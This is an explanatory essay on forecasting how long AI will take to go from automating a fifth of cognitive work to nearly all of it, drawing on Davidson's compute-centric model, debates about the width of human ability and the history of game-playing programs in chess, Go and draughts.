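# Estimating the gap from partial to full automation from the range of human ability and the history of game-playing AI

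## What is the gap from partial to full automation, and how does it become a number of years?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do part of people's mental work. Forecasters want to know how long it will take to get from AI that does a sizeable part of that work to AI that can do practically all of it, a period they call the takeoff. Governments and companies can adapt as they go if the takeoff lasts fifty years, but they will have almost no time to notice what is happening and respond if it lasts a month.

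Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate early estimate in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated the length of the takeoff in years by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much harder it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do only a fifth of them. The speed is the rate at which developers gain the means to build more capable AI. Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, though he said the evidence only weakly informed that guess. The median takeoff in his simulations was three years.

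### Counting in FLOP

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Because the totals are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. An OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. The largest training run by July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind Davidson's summary. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a little over 2 OOMs more.

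Raw FLOP counts leave out much of the progress, because researchers also find more efficient algorithms. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson used 2020 algorithms as the baseline. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 amounts to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

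This conveniently puts chips, money and ideas on a single scale, but it requires assuming that some amount of computing would have been enough to build fully capable AI even with 2020's ideas, and that better ideas only reduce the amount needed. The scale therefore can't represent the view that full automation needs an entirely new kind of algorithm.

### What the 20% and the 100% refer to

The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. This includes nearly all office work and a surprising amount of manual work. For example, a plumber is performing cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do next, and only the work done with the hands isn't cognitive.

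Tasks need weights because some fill millions of working lives and others hardly occur. Davidson weighted each task by its share of everything people earned in 2020. Earnings from a task are the hours each person spent on it times their hourly pay, added up over everyone. If a country's workers earned $100 billion that year and $3 billion of it was for hours spent proofreading, proofreading would weigh 3%. The weights stay fixed at 2020 because the share of income that goes to a task tends to fall once machines take it over, so with up-to-date weights the measure would shrink just as AI advanced.

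Under the definitions, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. The definitions therefore exclude a system that could do the job only after a decade of reorganisation.

Partial automation means AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 pay. Full automation means AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together. The effective FLOP gap is the effective compute needed to train AI for full automation divided by the effective compute needed to train AI for partial automation. Davidson's best guesses, assuming 2020 algorithms, were 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation and 10³² FLOP for partial automation, a gap of 4 OOMs.

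Davidson called the choice of 20% as the starting point fairly arbitrary. At 5%, one or two isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to pass the threshold without showing much about AI in general. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, so the measurement would start too late. A 20% threshold at least has an economic meaning. World output was around $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so AI that did a fifth of that work would be worth something like $10 trillion a year.

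These estimates concern what AI could do, not how widely it is used. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guessed that, if developers manage to make AI safe to rely on, going from actual use in 20% of tasks to more than 95% would take about ten years, compared with about three for the capabilities. Automating a task also requires more than an AI that can perform it. There must be enough computers to run as many copies as it takes to replace everybody who does the task now. The three-year figure is for automation in this stricter sense, although the simple version of the calculation ignores the difference.

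### The landscape and the tide

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured the gap as a "landscape of human competence" slowly flooded by rising computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands half a century before he wrote, and human calculators and record clerks lost their jobs. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

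In Davidson's version of the landscape, the area of each patch of land stands for what people earned from the corresponding task in 2020, and the water level stands for the effective compute behind the most capable AI. The water covers a fifth of the land at partial automation and all of it at full automation. The gap is how far the water rises between the two.

The gap is the difference in difficulty between automating the easiest fifth of the work and automating the very hardest work. It doesn't measure how much work remains, which is always four fifths at the start. If all of the remaining work is only slightly harder to automate than the easiest fifth, the gap may be only 1 OOM. But if some of it is much harder, the gap is large, even if that part accounts for only 2% of the world's pay.

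Asking which jobs people find hard is not enough to tell which are hard to automate, because how hard a task is for people is a poor match for how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people find very hard to do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph is easy for people, but algorithms didn't match them until the 2010s.

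### From a distance to a number of years

The conversion is a division:

**years to cross the gap = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs of effective compute gained per year**

The speed depends on how much developers spend on the largest training run, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithms are. These three factors multiply together, so their growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year, computing per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, all compounded continuously. The total is 110% a year, and dividing by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to just under half an OOM a year. If a weaker AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP and full automation needs 10³⁶, the 6 OOMs between them take about 13 years.

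For the real estimate, Davidson first worked out how fast effective compute would grow if AI gave no help in its own development. It would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and about 0.4 later. Growth slows because the supply of chips is limited. Developers can enlarge their biggest training run for a while by giving it a larger share of the world's AI chips, but that share can't keep growing forever. Growth averages about 0.5 OOMs a year over the whole gap, so crossing the 4 OOMs would take about 8 years.

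Davidson thought that any gap from about 1 to about 8 OOMs was plausible, and the simple calculation passes that uncertainty straight through to the answer:

| Gap | At 0.5 OOMs a year | At 1 OOM a year | At 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

The two extreme corners, six months and sixteen years, are the aggressive and conservative cases in Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Even the left-hand column somewhat understates the spread. A 1 OOM gap would fall entirely in the early, faster phase and take closer to a year and a half, while an 8 OOM gap would fall mostly in the slow phase and take longer than sixteen years.

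The simple calculation also leaves out the most discussed part of the argument, that AI can help build better AI. Suppose AI does half of the research tasks. Human researchers can then put all their time into the other half, so the work done per year at least doubles. In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Output can rise further because AI will probably do far more of its own tasks than humans did. The ceiling depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the overall work. Under Davidson's assumptions, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.2 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 60. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the move from partial to full automation.

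Davidson built this feedback into a larger economic model. Modeling investment and its delays more carefully, but still without any help from AI, lengthened the takeoff from 8 years to about 12. Adding AI's contribution to research and to the economy shortened it to about 5 years, with the gap still at 4 OOMs.

The 3-year figure comes from running the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median falls below 5 years for two reasons. Some draws imply that AI at the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which Davidson took to be false, and replacing those draws lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than the average job, so that the feedback starts earlier. Takeoff lasted less than about ten months in 10% of runs and more than twelve years in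 another 10%.

The gap affected the length of the takeoff more than any other input except the compute needed for full automation. Perhaps surprisingly, a wider gap also makes full automation arrive earlier if the compute needed for it stays fixed. With a wider gap, 20% automation takes less compute, so AI reaches it sooner and starts speeding up research sooner. When Davidson narrowed the gap in the model enough to shorten the takeoff by two years, full automation came three years later.

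Davidson's speeds have gone out of date faster than the rest of the calculation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOMs a year before any improvement in algorithms, which equals Davidson's initial rate for all sources of progress combined. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an earlier finding that the computing needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year up to 2023, and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall for 2023 to 2025. With the threefold figure, the total speed is about 1.2 OOMs a year, and a gap of 4 OOMs takes about three and a half years without any feedback. The higher figures would cut that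 to about two years, but they measure how much less computing later models need to reach a level that others have already reached, and the same savings may not apply to reaching new levels. Any of these rates could also slow, because the limit on chips still applies.

Davidson had to assume the strength of the feedback, but evaluators have since started trying to measure it inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

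### Why nobody can measure the gap directly

Better data on how fast effective compute grows don't help estimate the size of the gap. Measuring the gap would require training one AI that just reaches 20% automation and another that just reaches 100%, then comparing how much effective compute each required. Nobody had built either AI in 2023, and nobody has yet built one that reaches 100%.

It is also hard to know when AI has passed the lower mark. No one keeps a list of all cognitive tasks with the pay attached to each, new tasks keep appearing, and a model's test score does not show whether a firm could profitably put it to work within a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that most of its measures of capability are not straightforward to measure, and that some may be artefacts of the growth model. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model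 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Davidson reached 4 OOMs by weighing several weak pieces of evidence from machine learning and biology. Two kinds of indirect evidence have drawn particular interest because both compare AI's progress with existing differences in ability between people.

One is the range of human ability. Some people can do only the simplest paid work, and others can do the most demanding. If a small difference in brains separates them, perhaps a small increase in effective compute separates an AI that can do some jobs from an AI that can do them all. Psychologists express differences in ability in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of spread. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. A common IQ scale has an average of 100 and an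 SD of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130, which is two SDs above the average.

The other clue is the history of AI in games. Programs for chess, Go and draughts (checkers) started out worse than casual players and ended up better than any human, and the dates are on record. The crossing time is how long a program took to get from one end of the human range to the other. Chess and Go players also have Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to a given chance of winning. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to take about 91% of the points in a long match, counting a draw as half, whether the ratings are 1400 and 1000 or 2800 and 2400. Elo therefore measures the distance from amateur to champion in odds of winning, which still has to be converted into computing power.

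Davidson thought the two kinds of evidence conflicted. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only 1 or 2 OOMs, and he used them in the strongest case for a fast takeoff. He used the history of games in the case for a slow takeoff. AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that it will cross the range in most paid work in under ten years. He offered several ways to reconcile the evidence but settled on none, and called the matter "a very important topic for further investigation".

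## How wide is the range of human ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that human minds span only a small part of the scale of intelligence. He called the usual scale, from "village idiot" to Einstein, parochial, because people deal socially only with other people and so mistake the human part for the whole. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end. If human minds are that close together, an AI that can do some people's jobs may need only a little more effective compute to do everyone's.

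### The case that the range is narrow

Yudkowsky starts by noting that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he describes any genetic differences between them as minor "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs.

Most of the essay concerns how far intelligence could extend above Einstein. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes another 2008 text in which Yudkowsky bases a forecast on the same picture. In that forecast, AI moves slowly up the scale past mice and chimpanzees, while people keep calling it dumb because it can't speak fluently or write science papers. Then it crosses "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month. Whether language models have confirmed this forecast is still in dispute. Bostrom thought it would almost certainly be harder to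 build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to improve that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. All healthy human brains share one design, and only small adjustments separate the least able people from the most able.
2. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein is therefore small compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to the village idiot.
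3. The effort of improving an AI from one level to another is roughly proportional to the distance between brains at those two levels.
4. So AI will cross the human range much faster than it climbed from chimpanzee level to the bottom of that range.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom don't state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, noticed a related problem. The passage about the creeping AI explains why people might not notice progress below the human level and so be surprised when AI arrived, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining steps are easy.

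Even if all three premises are true, they support only a comparative conclusion. Suppose developers take forty years to get AI from chimpanzee level to the bottom of the human range, and the human range is a tenth as wide as that gap. Crossing it at the same pace would still take four years. Crossing it in a month would require a far narrower range or much faster progress by then, and the similarity of human brains is not evidence for any particular figure.

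### The case that the range is wide

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be way off to the right. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, an analysis from a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the detailed case for something like Hofstadter's view. It compares the human range with the space below it and leaves open how far intelligence could reach above it. These are its main figures:

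| Skill | Low performer | High performer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | The least productive researchers in a laboratory | Often at least 10 times the output |
| Programming | Less productive programmers | About 10 times the output, though this is disputed |
| Putnam mathematics competition | 0 points (a third of entrants) | 100 points |
| Chess | About 800 Elo (beginner) | About 2800 Elo (world champion) |
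| Running 100 metres | Mediocre runner | 2 times as fast |
| Running a mile | Mediocre runner | 4 times as fast |

The research figure comes from a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley. AI Impacts adds that some people have to work ten times harder than others to pass their high-school classes, and that the accuracy of people's painting ranges from work that is hard to tell from a photograph to work that is arguably hard to tell from a monkey's. Most of the comparisons leave out the general public. People who enter the Putnam competition or get hired by a laboratory are already well above average at the relevant skill, so the full range must be wider.

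The group concludes that the range from mediocre ability to genius may be many times larger than the range below mediocre, but this depends on the scale. If a mediocre researcher's output is 1 and a top researcher's is 10, then on a linear scale the top researcher is nine units above the mediocre one, who is only one unit above zero. But forecasters measure the automation gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where each step is a tenfold increase. On that scale, the top researcher is one step above the mediocre one, and zero is infinitely far below both.

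The chess figures have a similar problem. The 2000 Elo points between beginner and champion amount to odds of 100,000 to 1, but those odds still have to be converted into computing power.

Ratios can also make the range look narrow. For *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements. For each set, he ranked people from lowest to highest and divided the result of the 999th person in a thousand by that of the 2nd. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.5 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning test. He concluded that people differ much less than they usually believe.

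The ratio for IQ was 2.3, but IQ ratios mean little because today's scales have no true zero. Someone two SDs above the average has an IQ of 130 and someone two SDs below has 70, a ratio of about 1.9. If the publisher rescaled the test to an average of 500 and an SD of 100, the same two people would score 700 and 300, a ratio of 2.3, with no change in their abilities.

### How the choice of test and people changes the range

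The psychologist William Stephenson, who reviewed Wechsler's book in 1936, thought the small ratios held for physical traits but not for mental ones. His counterexample was an intelligence test that about 400 applicants to University College London took each year. The 2nd person in a thousand scored 50 and the 999th scored 400, a ratio of 8. The test had a time limit, and the slowest candidates rarely finished a question. With more questions and more time, the best candidates would gain many more points and the weakest hardly any. Stephenson thought a wide enough mix of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds.

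A difficult test can also distort the range by failing to separate people at the low end. A third of the Putnam entrants scored zero, though they were presumably far better at mathematics than most adults. A school arithmetic test would easily separate them from the average adult but might not separate them from the winner.

The bottom of the range is even more a matter of choice than the top. Some people are in comas and can't do any task, and AI Impacts has the impression that there is a continuous spread of people between them and the champions. If people in comas count, the range for nearly every skill starts at zero. Bostrom concedes in a note that human intelligence, strictly speaking, goes down to about zero, and he restricts a related comparison to normally functioning adults. That restriction seems sensible for a forecast about paid work, but it is still a choice, and it changes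 the answer because the ratio of best to worst grows without limit as the worst approaches zero.

Practice widens the range a great deal. Every world chess champion was once a beginner, so one person can cover nearly the whole 2000 points in a lifetime. Much of the spread in chess therefore comes from differences in study and would exist even if everyone had equally good brains. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, where it first appeared, suggested that something similar happens with reasoning. Einstein and the village idiot can both learn a language without lessons, recognise objects and understand roughly what other people want. They differ much more in deliberate reasoning, where the best thinkers learn methods that their culture took centuries to develop and practise them for hours every day.

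It isn't obvious how to treat practice in a forecast about AI, because the training that developers pay for is a kind of practice too. Suppose two people aged thirty have spent 10 hours and 10,000 hours on chess. If only chess counts, the expert has had 1,000 times as much training, which is 3 OOMs. But both have been awake for about 175,000 hours, so they hardly differ in total experience. Counting only chess hours resembles training a separate program for each skill, while counting all waking hours is closer to training one general model.

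Motivation also matters, particularly for measures of output. A bored programmer who works half the day will produce half as much as an equally able colleague who works all day. Yudkowsky pointed out in a reply at Overcoming Bias that circumstances can have the same effect. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum while the other was free to do physics and write letters, a historian ranking them by achievement would judge the second far more intelligent.

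### How similar brains can perform so differently

Human brains share a design, and human performance varies widely on many tasks. Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, accepts both points but thinks the shared design tells us little about how quickly AI will cross the range of human performance. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some go several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car at home might look at them and expect that, once their own car reached two miles an hour, it would soon be going hundreds of miles an hour too.

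That would be a mistake, because a slow car in the yard may just have a broken fuel tank. Fixing it takes an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car. The home-made car is slow because nobody has done that work yet, and the history of cars suggests it could take two centuries. Similarly, the smartest people may be better copies of the same design rather than better designs. Grace also points out that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago but did not quickly surpass living humans after that.

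Harmful mutations could explain why some copies work better than others. Each generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them by leaving their carriers with fewer surviving children. Suppose each child gets an average of *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces its carrier's number of surviving children by a fraction *s*. When the average person carries *n* of them, selection removes about *n* × *s* per person in each generation. The number stops changing when losses equal gains:

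***n* = *U* / *s***

With one new mutation per child and a cost of 1% each, the average person would carry about 100. By chance some people would carry more than others. In the simplest version of this model the SD is the square root of the average, here 10, so about two thirds of people would carry between 90 and 110. If many of the mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

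The formula doesn't include how hard it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts therefore argues that we should expect noticeable differences between people whether improving a mind is easy or hard, so we learn little about AI from seeing them. Grace allows that the differences would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to how hard it would be to design a slightly smarter human.

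This is a good answer to the third premise, but it doesn't show that AI will cross the range slowly. An AI could resemble the broken rocket car. Bostrom describes a case in which programmers have everything they need except one key insight, and when they find it, AI leaps from below human level to far above it. In the session on that chapter, the reading-group participant replied that this is conceivable but rarely happens on a large scale in other projects. Grace's explanation also depends on harmful mutations causing much of the variation in intelligence, which she treats as a serious possibility but doesn't try to establish.

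The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and AI Impacts' evidence convincing, and looked for ways to reconcile them in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He was not satisfied with mutations as an explanation. However many there are, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein, so it seems odd that AI should take so long to cross the smaller gap.

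The human range in chess may be unusually wide because people are using the wrong mental equipment for it. Alexander imagines a girl whose $5,000 gaming computer can run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. The brain may be in a similar position. It does very complicated calculations in milliseconds to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. A bad chess player would be using a tiny part of the brain's power, and a grandmaster would have found a way to use much more, so the worst human play could be almost as bad as chess can get.

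On this theory, AI should cross the human range quickly in tasks that human brains evolved to do. Driving looks like one, since it mostly involves recognising objects and steering around them. Alexander rejected the theory partly because self-driving cars in 2017 had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. They have improved a lot since, but that took years, so his objection holds up.

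Self-driving cars fit another of Alexander's theories better. An AI can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. Self-driving cars judge distances precisely and react in a split second, but Alexander thought they coped badly with ice or animals in the road.

Alexander still found it surprising that the average landed inside the human range so often. One reader of the essay suggested that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, so there are none for tasks like compiling spreadsheets. If that's right, the well-known examples overstate how often AI spends a long time in the human range, because they leave out skills where AI crossed that range so quickly that nobody thought to organise a match.

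Alexander's last suggestion is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and humans span most of the scale. On a hypothetical "zoological IQ" scale, mice might score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would be so far above other animals that a person could be much less intelligent than Einstein and still much smarter than a chimpanzee. If AI took five years to reach 20 and kept gaining four points a year, it would pass the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty, spending about three quarters of that time within the human range.

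The scores are invented, apart from some loose support from brain sizes, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of steady gains. If AI doubled its score every five years instead, it would go from 50 to 200 in ten years rather than thirty-seven. Alexander also saw that the theory could imply faster progress. If evolution raised intelligence that far in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent but can be made bigger mostly by adding hydrogen.

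### Which kind of width matters for automation

A wide range of human ability can mean that people's brains are built very differently, that their test scores are far apart, that some people produce much more than others, or that a machine matching the best people takes much more effort to build than one matching the worst. In the comments at Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished between the effort needed to design a mind and what that mind can accomplish. Salamon thought chimpanzees were obviously much further from humans than humans are from each other on the first scale, but less obviously so on the second. Yudkowsky agreed that the two scales were different and that the comparison was less clear on the second, but doubted that they diverged as much as the commenters supposed.

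A wide range of human scores on a task can correspond to a trivial difference in difficulty for a machine. In mental arithmetic, many people struggle to multiply two-digit numbers, while a few prodigies can multiply ten-digit numbers. The method taught in schools takes 4 single-digit multiplications for a pair of two-digit numbers and 100 for a pair of ten-digit numbers, and the same simple circuit can do all of them.

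By contrast, people differ little in their ability to pick things up. Almost any healthy adult can take a mug out of a cupboard, but getting robots from clumsy to normal has been very hard. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that robotic grasping had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level in twenty years.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in output. Wechsler believed that geniuses have only slightly more capacity than other superior people but produce vastly more. This could happen if, for example, output depends on the product of several abilities. If research requires five separate abilities, a scientist who is 2.5 times as good as another at each may produce almost 100 times as much.

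Output also depends on what other people are like. On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky imagined a virus that kills so many high-IQ people that the whole distribution shifts down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, but some of them would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. In the new one, they would seem bright from an early age and get the education to match. So knowing that one person is a physicist and another a janitor tells us how they rank against each other but not how far apart they are.

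The automation gap is about the effort of building machines, measured in effective compute, and similarity of design is a poor guide to that effort. Most recent large language models share one basic design, the transformer, but their training compute differs by several orders of magnitude. Likewise, two human brains could have the same parts in the same places and still correspond to AI systems that require very different amounts of training compute.

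So Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about design, and AI Impacts' figures are mostly about scores and output. Neither can be converted into OOMs without further information. AI Impacts accepts this and says that human variation alone supports almost no conclusions about the pace of AI progress. Knowing what causes the variation would help. For example, if spending more energy on thinking made people substantially smarter, that would suggest that scaling up an AI brings large gains. Comparisons of brain size with IQ are an attempt to find such evidence. AI Impacts' other evidence comes from actual machines, mainly programs for board games.

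## How many years did AI take to pass from amateur to superhuman play?

AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human at chess, more than 30 years at Go and more than 33 at draughts. These figures come from short case studies that AI Impacts published in 2020, which give dates for the history Davidson used in the case for a slow takeoff. Each figure depends on which low and high human levels the researchers chose and when the best program first reached them.

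For chess, the levels are Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 and counts 49 years from beginner to superhuman play. The count starts in 1957 with the first complete chess program, whose rating of about 800 comes from a graph by Moravec. AI Impacts couldn't find Moravec's source. The count ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings and the best human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Counting only to that match would give 40 years.

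The draughts dates are rougher. Arthur Samuel showed a program on television in 1956, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that it played at least at beginner level, partly because of a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it. By 1962 the program had beaten a man who became Connecticut champion four years later. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title without winning a game after Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer.

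*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) counts from some time before 1987 to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts from the war game's release in 1998 to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa five games to none.

AI Impacts also studied two image-recognition tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that AI crossed the human range in only three years. The other task is spotting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in pictures of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* puts that crossing at about ten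 years, although the first and last systems in the study are twenty years apart.

| Task | Start level | End level | Years | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 800 Elo (1957) | Rating above the best human's (2006) | About 49 | The 1957 rating has no known source |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Beats the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 | Early strengths are informed guesses |
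| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | Draws with the world champion (1994) | About 38, at least 33 | Thin evidence at the start, an unfinished match at the end |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game (1998) | Beats a high-ranking professional (2018) | About 21 | The start rests on private conversations, and AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people (2012) | Better of two trained people (2015) | 3 | Very few people at either level |
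| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert (1996) | Expert (2016) | "Around ten", or 20 by the dates | It starts near the top, so it covers little of the range |

### Go from 1968 to 2017

Go has the most detailed record, because enthusiasts have logged matches between people and programs for decades. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps. To make a game even, the weaker player can place several stones on the board before the opponent moves, and each handicap stone is worth about one amateur rank. A program that needs eleven stones to play evenly against an amateur 6-dan is therefore at about 6 kyu.

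The first Go program, which Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968, "could just beat a beginner", according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Another program lost to a novice in 1971. By 1973 Jon Diamond, at London University, had a program that played at about 20 to 25 kyu, so Grace's start date is cautious. On this evidence, AI took between 44 and 49 years to go from amateur to superhuman play in Go, about as long as in chess.

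From the 1980s until about 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat young trainee professionals, who were roughly amateur 6-dan in strength. The fewer handicap stones a program needed, the larger the prize. The match list at computer-go.info shows Goliath winning with 17 stones in 1991, and HandTalk with 13 in 1995 and 11 in 1997. No program won with nine, and the top prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars, for winning without a handicap, went unclaimed.

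HandTalk's strength is still uncertain. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave it a 17-stone handicap and won, which would put it below 20 kyu rather than at 6 kyu. The commercial version he played may have been weaker, and he had studied its mistakes over many games. According to the site, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve their results by nine stones or more. Estimates for this period could easily be off by ten ranks, depending on whether the opponent had played the program before.

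Progress in Go sped up after 2006, when researchers published Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method simulates many continuations of the game, concentrating on the moves that have led to good results in earlier simulations. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional after receiving a nine-stone handicap. In 2012 Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a handicap of only four stones. The strongest amateurs were still ahead in games without a handicap. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in October 2015.

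That same month AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in private. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. In January 2017 it won 60 fast online games in a row against top professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0.

| Level reached | Program | Year | Years until AlphaGo beat Ke Jie |
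|---|---|---|---|
| Just beats a beginner | Zobrist's | 1968 | 49 |
| 20–25 kyu | Diamond's | 1973 | 44 |
| About 6 kyu, judging by the Ing matches | HandTalk | 1997 | 20 |
| Amateur 2–3 dan, by its opponent's estimate | MoGo | 2008 | 9 |
| 6 dan on an online server, in fast games | Zen | 2012 | 5 |
| Beats a 2-dan professional without a handicap | AlphaGo | 2015 | About 1½ |

### Where the clock starts

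The crossing took forty-nine years if the range starts at a beginner, or eighteen months if it starts at the lowest professional rank. Programs took about forty of the forty-nine years to reach the level of a good club player. DeepMind crossed the shorter range almost as soon as it had a working program.

In chess, too, the time is shorter when measured from professional rather than average play, but the difference is less dramatic. AI Impacts puts average play at about 1500 Elo and professional play at 2200. The leading program on the Swedish list was rated 1631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and a program on that list passed the best humans in 2005, so going from slightly above average to the top took a little over twenty years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 survey by Grace, found a fairly smooth gain of 50 points a year between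 1985 and 2007. At that rate, getting from 2200 to Kasparov's 2851 takes 13 years. In limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, it took 18 years to get from "better than average" play in 1997 to an unbeatable program in 2015, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

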